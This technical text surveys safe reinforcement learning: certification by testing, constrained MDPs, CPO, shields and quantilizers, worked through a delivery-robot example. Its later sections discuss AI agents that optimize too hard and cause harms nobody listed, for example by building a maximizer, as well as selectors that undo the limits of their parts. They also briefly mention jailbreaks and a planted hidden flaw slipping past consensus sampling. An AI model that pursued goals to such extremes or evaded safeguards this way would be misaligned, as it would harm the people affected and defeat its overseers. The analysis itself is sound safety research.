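A test of the finished combination avoids most of these difficulties, because it samples the states that the combination visits and includes every interaction between the parts. It requires as many runs as a test of any other policy. A limit of 0.3% requires 1,000 clean runs, which take about 17 hours at one minute each. A simulator can be faster, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

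The number of test runs grows with the number of combinations. Ten parts can form 1,023 different non-empty groups, even if there is only one way to combine each group. Testing each with 1,000 runs takes about a million runs, and the 95% confidence then applies to each result separately. If a designer tests 20 combinations that each fail in 0.3% of runs, the probability that at least one passes by luck is 64%. By the union bound, 95% confidence in all 20 results requires about 2,000 clean runs for each. For all 1,023 groups, it requires about 3,300 each, or 3.4 million in total. A designer can use fewer runs by choosing one combination based on some initial runs and then certifying it with 1,000 fresh ones. If it fails and the designer tries another, the permitted error again has to be divided among the attempts.

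*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reduces the testing needed by learning from tests of other policies. For each new policy, the method concentrates simulated runs near the boundary between success and failure, and a learned model uses the results to estimate the policy's risk. The method then approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller takes over.

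In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the method used about 152 runs per policy. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method's guarantee is weaker than these results. It ensures only that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%, where "unsafe" means failing in more than 5% of a specified mix of operating conditions. If the method approved only a fifth of all policies, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

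The saving is also smaller than it appears. By the scenario formula, 59 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%, and they require no data from other policies. Jang and colleagues used 500 calibration policies, and they consider at least 500 scenarios per policy enough for reliable labels. With 500 scenarios each, labeling the calibration policies alone takes 250,000 runs.

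Their guarantee also requires the new policy to come from the same random source as the calibration policies, and they warn that selecting policies violates this assumption. A set of randomly chosen combinations could calibrate the method for another random combination, but not for one a designer picked because it earned the highest reward.

A robot that forms a new combination of policies for each task has no time to test it, so relying on direct testing removes much of the benefit of combining policies without further training. A verified shield placed after the combination would need only one certificate for all 1,023 groups. But if the shield is a neural network, that certificate requires a worst-case error bound, which is much harder to obtain for a robot with dozens of state variables than for a vehicle with two.

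## Constrained reinforcement learning as an alternative

A designer can train one policy to do the task and stay within a safety limit, instead of combining separate task and safety controllers. The usual guarantee is that the policy stays within the limit on average, and it covers only that policy.

### Reward under a limit on cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an MDP with a cost at each step as well as a reward, and a limit d on the expected total cost. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) sets out the theory. If V_r(π) is the expected reward of a policy and V_c(π) its expected cost, the problem is

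$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

At the delivery robot's first junction, the short route yields 1.5 more reward than the long one but leads to a fall with probability 0.05. If the probability of a fall can be at most 0.02, the best policy takes the short route 40% of the time and has an expected reward of 7.6. It has to choose at random, because always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long one yields only 7.

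Many algorithms turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* charges the policy λ for each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard result called strong duality, which applies if some policy meets the limit, normally by some margin. We then find the highest L for each λ, and the smallest of these values equals the highest reward available within the limit. For the robot, the right λ is 30, because 30 × 0.05 cancels the short route's advantage of 1.5.

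A *primal-dual* algorithm searches for this price by alternating two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, then adjusts λ according to how far the policy's cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c(\pi) - d)\}$$

(Feng and colleagues print the reward value where their constraint value belongs in this step, presumably by mistake.) With a step size η of 400, the robot's training goes as follows if it finds the best policy in every round:

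| Round | λ | Charge for the short route | Route chosen | Probability of a fall | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | short | 0.05 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.6 | short | 0.05 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.2 | short | 0.05 | 36 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.8 | long | 0 | 28 |
| 5 | 28 | 1.4 | short | 0.05 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 2.0 | long | 0 | 32 |
| 7 | 32 | 1.6 | long | 0 | 24 |

Rounds 3 to 7 then repeat forever. The robot takes the short route in two of every five rounds, so its average probability of falling is exactly 0.02. But no single round produces the best policy, and a designer who stops after round 5 gets a robot that falls in 5% of runs. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which can reduce these swings but may not remove them. The robot also breaks the limit in each of the first three rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that Lagrangian training does not prevent such violations while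 the multiplier is adapting.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and co-authors introduced *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) in 2017 to control cost during training as well. Each update changes the policy's parameters by an amount Δ that solves an approximate problem:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) + b^{\top}\Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

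Here g and b estimate how reward and cost change with the parameters, and H approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The last condition keeps the new policy in a *trust region* where these estimates should still be accurate.

Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter θ and takes the short route with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This probability starts at 20%, which gives a 1% chance of falling. Based on the gradient, raising θ by 1.25 should increase the chance of falling to exactly the 2% limit, but the robot then takes the short route 47% of the time and falls in 2.3% of runs. With δ = 0.01, θ can rise by only 0.35, and the predicted chance of falling, 1.28%, is much closer to the true 1.31%.

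CPO also checks each proposed step and shortens it if necessary. In longer tasks this check is itself approximate, because it uses data from states the old policy visited. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) point out that the accuracy of such bounds depends heavily on the size of the trust region, and that these methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

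Researchers are still extending both approaches. For robot control, *PPO-EAL* (2026) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for breaking the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses the problem in the table above, where only the average over rounds converges. *CSPO* (2026) and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) propose other variants. None of the newer methods is the agreed leader. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the common learning algorithm PPO, still serve as baselines in work from 2026.

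### What a limit on the average permits

Even a policy that meets its limit on expected cost exactly can be dangerous in individual episodes. For example, a limit of 25 allows a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode, but also one with a cost of 0 in 75% of episodes and 100 in the rest, because both have an expected cost of 25.

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives some protection against extreme episodes:

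$$P(\text{cost} \ge m) \;\le\; \frac{d}{m}$$

With d = 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, but the inequality does not limit how often the cost exceeds 25. For example, a policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the others averages 24.96. To guarantee that at most 1% of episodes cost 100 or more, the designer would have to lower the limit to 1. An alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, known as the *conditional value at risk*. Of the two policies that average 25, the first has a conditional value at risk of 100 for the worst 25% of episodes, and the second has one of 25.

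*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) provides evidence of how often this happens when learning from a fixed log of earlier runs. It uses 15 simulated tasks in which robots walk, run or drive, with a cost budget of 20 or 25 per episode. The reference policy, called the "oracle", imitates only the logged runs that truly stayed within budget. The table compares it with imitating every run and with imitating the runs that the paper's method selects.

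| Runs imitated | Tasks with average cost within budget | Upper limit on the share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 of 15 | 62.7% |
| Only those truly within budget | 12 of 15 | 24.3% |
| Selected by the method | 12 of 15 | 22.4% |

The percentages are 90% upper confidence limits. The last two rows are based on 7,500 episodes, so their observed rates are only slightly lower. Haroon and Fleming conclude that even the oracle exceeds the budget in a quarter of episodes because the usual criterion constrains the average cost and not the tail. This explains only part of the figure, since the oracle's average cost is over budget on three tasks. On the other twelve, the upper limits range from 6% to 35% and average 19%. The task with the 35% limit had an average cost of 21, within the budget of 25.

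### Certifying the data or the policy

*Certified Safety Curation* gives a guarantee about the training data. Its method trains a network to score states, using pairs of short clips labelled only by which clip is safer. It averages these scores over each logged run and keeps the runs with the highest averages. It then uses 200 randomly chosen runs, each labelled as within or over budget, to test whether at most 25% of the selected runs are over budget. If the evidence is too weak, it issues no certificate and returns a more cautious selection.

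The method has at most a 10% probability of issuing a certificate for a selection with too many unsafe runs. Because this is a joint probability, certificates can be unreliable where they are rare. On one driving task, the method issued a certificate in about 5% of trials, and all of those certificates were wrong.

A policy trained on mostly safe runs may still be unsafe. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected runs exceeded the cost budget of 20, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59. The oracle failed on the same task even though its training data contained no unsafe runs. Imitation errors can take a robot to states that the selected runs never visited.

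To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran each one for 2,000 new episodes. On 10 of the 15 tasks, all five trained policies passed a test showing, with 90% confidence for each policy, that its expected cost was within budget. This test supports a stronger claim about a policy than the data certificate does, but it requires running the policy, which the designer may have wanted to avoid. The data certificate is available earlier, and a designer can reuse the same selection with other learning methods.

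They tried this with a constrained decision transformer, a network that takes a target cost as an input. It was the strongest of their baselines that require a cost for every step. When trained on all the data, it exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks. When retrained on certified selections from four tasks, including those two, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. On a task from another set of simulations, one of three retrained policies exceeded the budget, even though imitating all the data was safe there. The certificate for the selection remains valid whichever learner is trained on that selection, but the cost of the resulting policy has to be tested separately.

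In the same experiments, constrained training did not always meet even its limit on average cost. The transformer stayed within budget on 5 of the 15 tasks, and two other constrained methods did so on 4 and 2. Lowering the transformer's target cost rarely helped on the harder navigation tasks. On one of these tasks, which had a budget of 25, its actual cost stayed near 100 at every target.

### Combining policies that meet the limit

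Suppose two policies each meet the same expected-cost limit. If the robot picks one at random before an episode and follows it to the end, its expected cost is the weighted average of theirs, so it also meets the limit. For example, choosing one of the five policies from rounds 3 to 7 with equal probability at the start of each episode gives exactly the best constrained policy, with a reward of 7.6 and a 2% probability of falling.

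Switching policies during an episode can break the limit. In the lift example, if a fall has a cost of 1, policies A and B each have an expected cost of 0.5, but switching between them can raise the expected cost to 1. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing among stored policies by reward alone, as ordinary generalized policy improvement does, may violate a constraint that those policies met.

They also use a mixture that chooses afresh at every step but has the same expected cost as picking one policy at the start. Let ρ_i(s,a) be the expected number of times that policy i visits state s and takes action a, discounted if the costs are. With weights α_i that sum to 1, the mixture takes action a with probability

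$$\pi(a\,|\,s) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s,a')}$$

A policy therefore has more influence in states that it visits often. In the building with two corridors, this prevents the fall. The western policy never enters the east corridor, so it has no weight there, and the eastern policy brakes at the stairs as usual. If a run ends at the first failure and there is no discounting, the probability of failure is an expected cost, so the mixture also keeps a shared risk threshold. However, the designer has to know how often each policy visits each state, which is hard to estimate for a robot with many state variables.

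### Comparisons with provably safe methods

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports an early benchmark of three ways to enforce a verified safe set: replacing an unsafe action, projecting it to the nearest safe one, or letting the policy choose only among safe actions. The benchmark used a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unprotected algorithms still produced violations after their training had converged.

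Replacing actions gave the best average reward. On the quadrotor, adding a penalty whenever the safety mechanism intervened raised the reward above the average of the unprotected algorithms. But those algorithms had no cost limit, so the benchmark doesn't compare shielding with constrained training. The same is true of Pranger and Könighofer's experiment.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes that comparison directly. The shield learns a model of the machine's dynamics and estimates the model's uncertainty. It accepts a proposed action only if the model predicts, with high probability, that a backup controller could then return the machine to a verified safe set without a violation on the way. The table shows results at the end of training on six of the ten tasks, averaged over five training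 runs. Each cell gives the return and the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Pass an obstacle, easier layout | 32.2, 100% | 32.5, 100% | 32.9, 100% |
| Pass an obstacle, harder layout | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
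| Reach a place within a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.9, 97.4% | 22.9, 0% |
| Hop without falling | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

At the end of training, the shield prevented every violation on all ten tasks, while CPO did so on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one. On the moving cart, CPO's return was five times that of the shielded policy, but on the hill the shielded policy had a far higher return than both constrained methods. In the harder obstacle layout, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return but violated the constraint in every run.

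Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is not directly fair. The shield starts with a backup controller and a precomputed safe set, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian start with no knowledge of the dynamics. The measure also favors the shield, because it counts any violation as a failure, whereas the other two methods are trained to limit expected cost. Even the shield allowed violations early in training, before its model was accurate. In the hopping task, it overrode the learned policy at every step, so the perfect score came from the backup controller alone.

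In the earlier comparison by Sharpless and colleagues, Lagrangian methods also often achieved one objective but failed the other. Results on learning from fixed data are consistent with this, but they do not include a constrained reinforcement learning baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a shield improved the average of the worst 1% of results, most clearly on the largest of its four benchmarks.

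A shield can also enforce a limit on expected cost. In an example from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the best policy under a limit of 0.5 takes a risky action half the time, but a classical shield would block that action completely. Their method, ProSh, gives the robot a cost budget and uses a learned function to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action. If the proposed policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to meet it. At the delivery robot's junction, ProSh would change a policy that always takes the short route into one that takes it 40% of the time.

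This requires no model of the surroundings, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned costs. If the function estimated the risk of the short route at 2.5% when it was really 5%, the shield would let the robot take it 80% of the time, and the robot would fall in 4% of runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost that allows for such errors. In their experiments, they report far fewer violations on average, even early in training.

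### Conflicts and new tasks

Training one policy for both the task and the constraint can avoid conflicts that arise between parts designed separately. The task part enters the side passage in order to turn left, but a shield added afterwards forces it to turn right, away from the stairs, and it loses 10. A policy trained for the delivery reward with no falls allowed learns to stay out of the passage and loses only 1. A task policy trained with the shield in place can learn this too, but then the designer is no longer reusing an existing part unchanged.

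Joint training cannot produce a policy that satisfies two incompatible rules. Every policy for the aircraft in front of the wall either breaks the minimum-speed rule or hits the wall. If the designer sets the limit on violations of each rule to zero, at least one of the two multipliers rises in every round and neither ever falls. A multiplier that keeps growing can therefore be a sign that the rules conflict, although slow learning can cause the same growth.

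The main disadvantage is that the designer has to repeat the training for each new task. Even if the hazard stays the same, a new reward changes the right penalty for it. Suppose the delivery robot now loses 2 units of reward per minute instead of 1. The short route is then worth 7.5 and the long one 4, so the penalty has to rise from 30 to 70. At the old penalty, the risk subtracts only 1.5 from the short route's advantage of 3.5, so the robot always takes the short route and breaks the 2% limit.

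Feng and colleagues reduce the retraining by estimating the new price from stored policies. They evaluate each policy's reward and cost on the new task, then solve the dual problem for mixtures of those policies. In this example, that gives the correct price of 70. The robot then takes the action in each state that has the best combined value under any stored policy. In a grid world and two robot simulations, their method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives.

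Their theorem bounds how much the resulting policy loses in the Lagrangian, which is weaker than a bound on its constraint violation. With a Lagrange multiplier of 70, both routes have a Lagrangian value of 5.4, so a robot that always takes the short route loses nothing by this measure, yet it falls in 5% of runs. A shield that blocks the route past the stairwell would need no new multiplier, because its certificate does not depend on the reward.

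## Building mildly optimizing agents from bounded parts

Constrained training limits only the harms the designer has listed, and the policy still pursues its reward as hard as those limits allow. Some AI safety researchers want agents that don't pursue any goal this hard, because doing so can turn a small mistake in the goal into extreme results. One proposal is to build such an agent by combining task policies that each optimize only mildly with parts that avoid specified harms. The combined agent should do useful work, stay within known limits and be easier to check than one strong optimizer, because engineers can examine its parts separately.

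The idea draws on proposals to limit a system's effort, its task or its target. Taylor and colleagues (2016) want to limit effort. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they describe the problem of *mild optimization*, which is how to design systems that achieve their goals "pretty well, with pretty high probability" and then stop trying harder. MIRI distinguishes this from limiting how much change a system causes.

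In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that broad capabilities are best built by combining AI services with limited tasks, rather than by building a single general agent. The forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler argues that strong optimization for a bounded task can itself constrain what a system does, and he doesn't require the services to optimize mildly. He gives language translation as an example of a safe service that could far exceed human ability.

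*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to bring certain quantities into an acceptable range, so it has no reason to push them further.

The argument for assembling a safe agent from such parts needs four premises:

1. Every part is bounded.
2. The rule for combining the parts keeps the bound.
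3. The avoidance parts cover the harms that matter.
4. Whatever selects and weights the parts does not itself optimize strongly.

### Bounded goals and bounded effort

A system with a modest goal may still go to extremes to achieve it. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to make only 1,000 paperclips but uses every available resource to make sure that it has made exactly 1,000. A system that accepts any good enough plan can also go to extremes. If it needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible. MIRI adds that such a system might build a maximizer to do the work. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a reference policy's actions, is less likely to build one if the reference policy seldom does.

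Engineers already limit effort in simple ways, such as restricting how many moves ahead a chess program searches. But this works only if the system can't obtain more computing power or pass the work to another system. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody knew how to measure optimization in general. An engineer therefore can't certify that a part is mild the way they can certify that it never enters a stairwell.

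A limit on the density ratio is a usable substitute, but it requires a suitable reference policy. According to Taylor and colleagues, the main difficulty with quantilizers is finding a distribution where a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's plans solves the task. To succeed every time, a quantilizer must choose only from the best 0.1% of plans, and it may then cause harm up to 1,000 times as often as the reference policy. Its chance of causing harm is therefore at most 0.1% if the reference policy causes harm once in a million plans, and at most 10% if it does so once in 10,000.

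The reference policy's own risk can also be hard to estimate. *When to use quantilization* warns that in fully general, autonomous tasks, the demonstrated actions could have complex downstream effects. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Dividing a target among later steps

Dima and colleagues combine policies in a way that provably keeps a target. The user chooses one or more quantities to measure and an *aspiration*, a convex set of acceptable values for their expected totals. After each step, the agent computes a new aspiration for the rest of the run.

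Suppose the delivery robot should deliver an average of five parcels a day, and its morning round delivers two. The lift then works with probability 0.5. If it works, the robot can average anything from 0 to 10 further parcels, and if it doesn't, only 0 to 2. The robot can therefore achieve any average total from 2 to 8. Its target of 5 is halfway along this range, so it aims for the halfway point of whichever range it faces next. That means 5 more parcels if the lift works and 1 if it doesn't, which gives an average total of 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.

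In general, if e is the target after choosing action a in state s, the target in the next state s′ is

$$e(s') = V_{\min}(s') + \frac{e-Q_{\min}(s,a)}{Q_{\max}(s,a)-Q_{\min}(s,a)}\,\big(V_{\max}(s')-V_{\min}(s')\big)$$

where V and Q are the lowest and highest expected totals that the robot can achieve from a state or after an action.

The agent can choose its next action fairly freely because it can balance one action with another. Suppose the lift works and the robot prefers a short trip, after which it can average at most 4 more parcels. After a long trip, it would average at least 6. The robot can choose each trip with probability 0.5, aim for 4 after the short one and 6 after the long one, and still average 5. The proof is by induction. Each target is achievable when the agent sets it, and the rule for setting the next target ensures that it is achievable too.

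This rule can also keep the robot within a risk threshold if the measured quantity is 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise. In the lift example, a limit of 0.5 becomes a limit of 0.5 on each floor. This prevents the robot from using up the whole threshold twice, as it did under the switching controller. The remembered aspiration serves the same purpose as the violation budgets in robust shielding.

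The guarantee concerns averages, so a robot with a target of five parcels a day also meets it by delivering none on half of all days and ten on the rest. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that lead to low variance. Their method also needs a known, finite model in which no state can occur twice. For runs of limited length, including the time in the state prevents repeats.

With a single quantity, V_min and V_max come from policies that minimize and maximize it. With d quantities, the method uses d + 1 reference policies, which can also be extreme. The agent uses these policies to calculate what is achievable, but it needn't follow them. The agent is therefore mild because of its target, even though its parts may be strong optimizers. But if a learned part overestimates V_max, the agent may set a target it can't reach.

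### Harms that nobody listed

An avoidance part covers only harms that someone has specified. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a designer can forbid a house-building system to strip neighbouring houses for materials, but can't list every such side effect in advance. Penalizing all change would be a poor alternative, because the system could reduce its measured impact by building the house and then keeping the owner out.

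Unlisted harms matter more when the task part optimizes strongly. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that when resources are limited, optimizing some features of the world can be arbitrarily bad for features the objective leaves out. If a designer blocks one harmful shortcut, a strong optimizer takes the next most rewarding one. Mild task parts are meant to limit this damage, so avoidance parts can't replace them.

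Dima and colleagues propose safety criteria that need no list of harms. One is a state's *disordering potential*, the highest entropy (a measure of unpredictability) that any policy could produce in later events. The aim is to avoid states from which a malfunction could throw the surroundings into disorder. When each action has only one possible result, this potential is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. The measure does not distinguish harmful from harmless futures. A fall that ends the run leaves no further actions, so it has the lowest possible potential, zero. Dima and colleagues treat such criteria as heuristics and advise against minimizing any of them outright. Their agent would combine several into a score and make actions with better scores more probable.

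Some harms arise only from a sequence of acts that are each acceptable. Suppose the robot parks an empty trolley every night on the left or right side of a corridor, and the reference policy chooses each side with probability 0.5. One trolley on either side is harmless, but parking on the left 20 nights in a row blocks the fire door. Under the reference policy, this happens in about one in a million 20-night periods. A policy that always parks on the left only doubles the probability of each action it takes, but it blocks the door every time.

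A shield could count the trolleys and prevent this, but only if its designer thought of the rule. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where such sequences can occur. The safety bound for consensus sampling has a similar gap. Kalai and colleagues say their definition of harm leaves out societal harms and harms that arise from several interactions.

### How a selector can undo the parts' limits

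Suppose all the parts have the same reference policy ρ, and no part makes any action more than C times as probable as ρ does. If a selector picks a part *before* that part samples an action, the combined policy is a mixture of the parts, so it stays within the same limit. For a single decision, this holds however strongly the selector optimizes.

The result is different if each of N parts first proposes an action and the selector then takes the best proposal. The selector can choose an action a only if at least one part proposed it. If π is the combined policy and π_i is the policy of part i, the union bound therefore gives

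$$\pi(a) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(a) \;\le\; N\,C\,\rho(a)$$

Suppose a harmful plan has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference policy and gets the highest score, and each of 100 parts makes it ten times as probable. A selector that picks a part before seeing any proposals causes harm 0.1% of the time. A selector that takes the highest-scoring proposal from all 100 parts causes harm with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, which is close to the limit of 10%. Sampling a single part 100 times and keeping the best result has the same effect. Sampling until a plan passes a test also makes the passing plans more probable, by a factor of 1,000 if one plan in 1,000 passes.

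Picking a part before acting is not enough to preserve the parts' safety guarantees if the selector can pick again at every step. In the corridor with the trolleys, one part might always park on the left and another always on the right. Each part only doubles the probability of an action, but a selector that chooses between them each night can produce any sequence of left and right. A shared limit on whole trajectories still holds if the selector commits to one part for the whole run.

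Drexler argues that a system composed of rational agents need not maximize a utility function, but such a system still could. A planner that picks services to maximize one long-term score could make the whole system behave like a strong optimizer, even if every service stays within its own task. He lists the conditions for avoiding such emergent behaviour as a subject for further study, and claims only that his approach mitigates the problem of controlling general agents.

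### Four designs for the delivery robot

At its first junction, the delivery robot can take the short route, with a 5% chance of a fall, or the safe long route. Suppose it can also cut through a laboratory. This takes half a minute and never leads to a fall, but the robot may knock over samples, a harm nobody has listed. The reference policy takes the short route on 10% of trips and the laboratory route on one trip in 1,000.

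One design adds the values of a task part and an avoidance part, with a penalty of 40 for a fall. A second places a shield after this combination. A third trains a single policy with a 2% limit on falls. A fourth maximizes reward but can make no action more than twice as likely as it is under the reference policy.

| Design | Falls when the laboratory is closed | Trips through the laboratory when it is open |
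|---|---|---|
| Composition alone | 0% | 100% |
| Composition under a shield | 0% | 100% |
| Constrained training | 2% | 100% |
| Closeness to the reference policy | 1% | 0.2% |

The first result is fragile, because with a penalty below 30 the robot would always take the short route. The shield prevents this whatever the penalty, but neither the shield nor the cost limit covers the laboratory. Only closeness to the reference policy limits the unlisted harm, but it results in some falls.

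| Design | What it guarantees | What it must know | What a new task costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition alone | Depends on the rule: some mixtures keep a shared risk threshold, while averaged values give only a bound on lost return | The parts' values or probabilities, and how the parts affect each other | Little or no training, but a new check of the combination | Parts conflict, or errors in learned values change the choice |
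| Composition under a shield | Listed bad events never happen, whatever the parts do | Every possible result of each action, and the robot's current state | No new shield, but perhaps more training so that the parts work well with it | The model omits a result, nobody listed the harm, or the robot gets stuck |
| Constrained training | Expected cost stays within a limit, if training succeeds | A cost for each listed harm, and experience to learn from | New training and a new test | Single runs exceed the limit, or the policy breaks it while learning |
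| Closeness to a reference policy | No event becomes more than C times as probable, if C limits whole trajectories | The reference policy's probabilities and its accident rate | New training within the limit, but no new test of the reference policy | The limit becomes too loose in long runs, or a learned reference policy is wrong |

The designs can also work together. Suppose a task part keeps to the ratio limit of 2, and a shield replaces the short route with the long one. The robot then never falls and goes through the laboratory on 0.2% of trips. The shield can make the robot take the replacement action more often than the ratio limit allows, so an engineer has to check separately that taking this action often is harmless. If the shield instead rescaled the probabilities of the permitted actions, the robot would go through the laboratory on 0.25% of trips, slightly above the original limit.

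### What assembly saves

The best argument for composition is that it reuses work. Suppose a company has ten delivery tasks and five kinds of hazard, and each building contains a different combination of hazards. If the company trained a separate constrained policy for each task and combination of hazards, it could need up to 320. With composition, it needs ten task policies and five shields. It also has to check that the shields don't conflict, but there are only 26 ways to combine two or more of them. If a building's stairwell gets a new gate, an engineer can replace one shield without changing the task policies.

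Separate parts are also easier to inspect. An engineer can compare a part's behaviour with its one stated task and can often trace a failure to a single part. Taylor and colleagues expect conservative, low-impact and mildly optimizing systems to fail gracefully and to allow testing and modification while they run.

These benefits are smaller if the parts share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues point out that to get a hidden flaw past consensus sampling, an attacker has to plant it in more than k − s of the k models, where s is the assumed number of safe ones. But a single *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, often works on many models.

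The most serious argument against composition is that any agent that always completes a task, however many parts it has, must make successful runs 1/p times as probable on average, where p is the probability that the reference policy completes the task. Suppose a task has five steps and the reference policy gets each one right with probability 0.1, so it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts on average. A chain of five quantilizers, each of which keeps the best 10% of actions, completes it every time. Each part looks mild, but together they make successful runs 100,000 times as probable, as would a single quantilizer that kept only the best 0.001% of complete plans.

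Dividing the task still helps if each harm depends on only one step. If the reference policy's risk of an accident is at most one in a million at every step, from every state, then each quantilizer's risk is at most one in 100,000, and the whole chain's is at most one in 20,000. If a harm can depend on several steps together, as with the trolleys at the fire door, the density ratio guarantees only that the risk is at most 50%. To claim the one-in-20,000 limit, an engineer has to show that no harm arises from a combination of steps, which requires studying the whole agent.
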